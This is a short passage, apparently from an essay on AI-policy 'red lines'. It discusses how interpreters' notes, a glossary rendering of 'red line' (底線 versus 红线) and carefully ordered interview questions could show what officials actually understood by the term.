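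Interpreters' notes from the second day could be even more useful. The University of Hong Kong's glossary gives 底線 for "red line", so the officials may have heard a different word from the one in the written statement. In that case we could learn nothing about 红线 from their enthusiasm. An interview with one of those officials would also help if the interviewer first asked what should happen to a developer who crossed a line. Someone who is first asked whether the word mattered will probably think of a reason it did.
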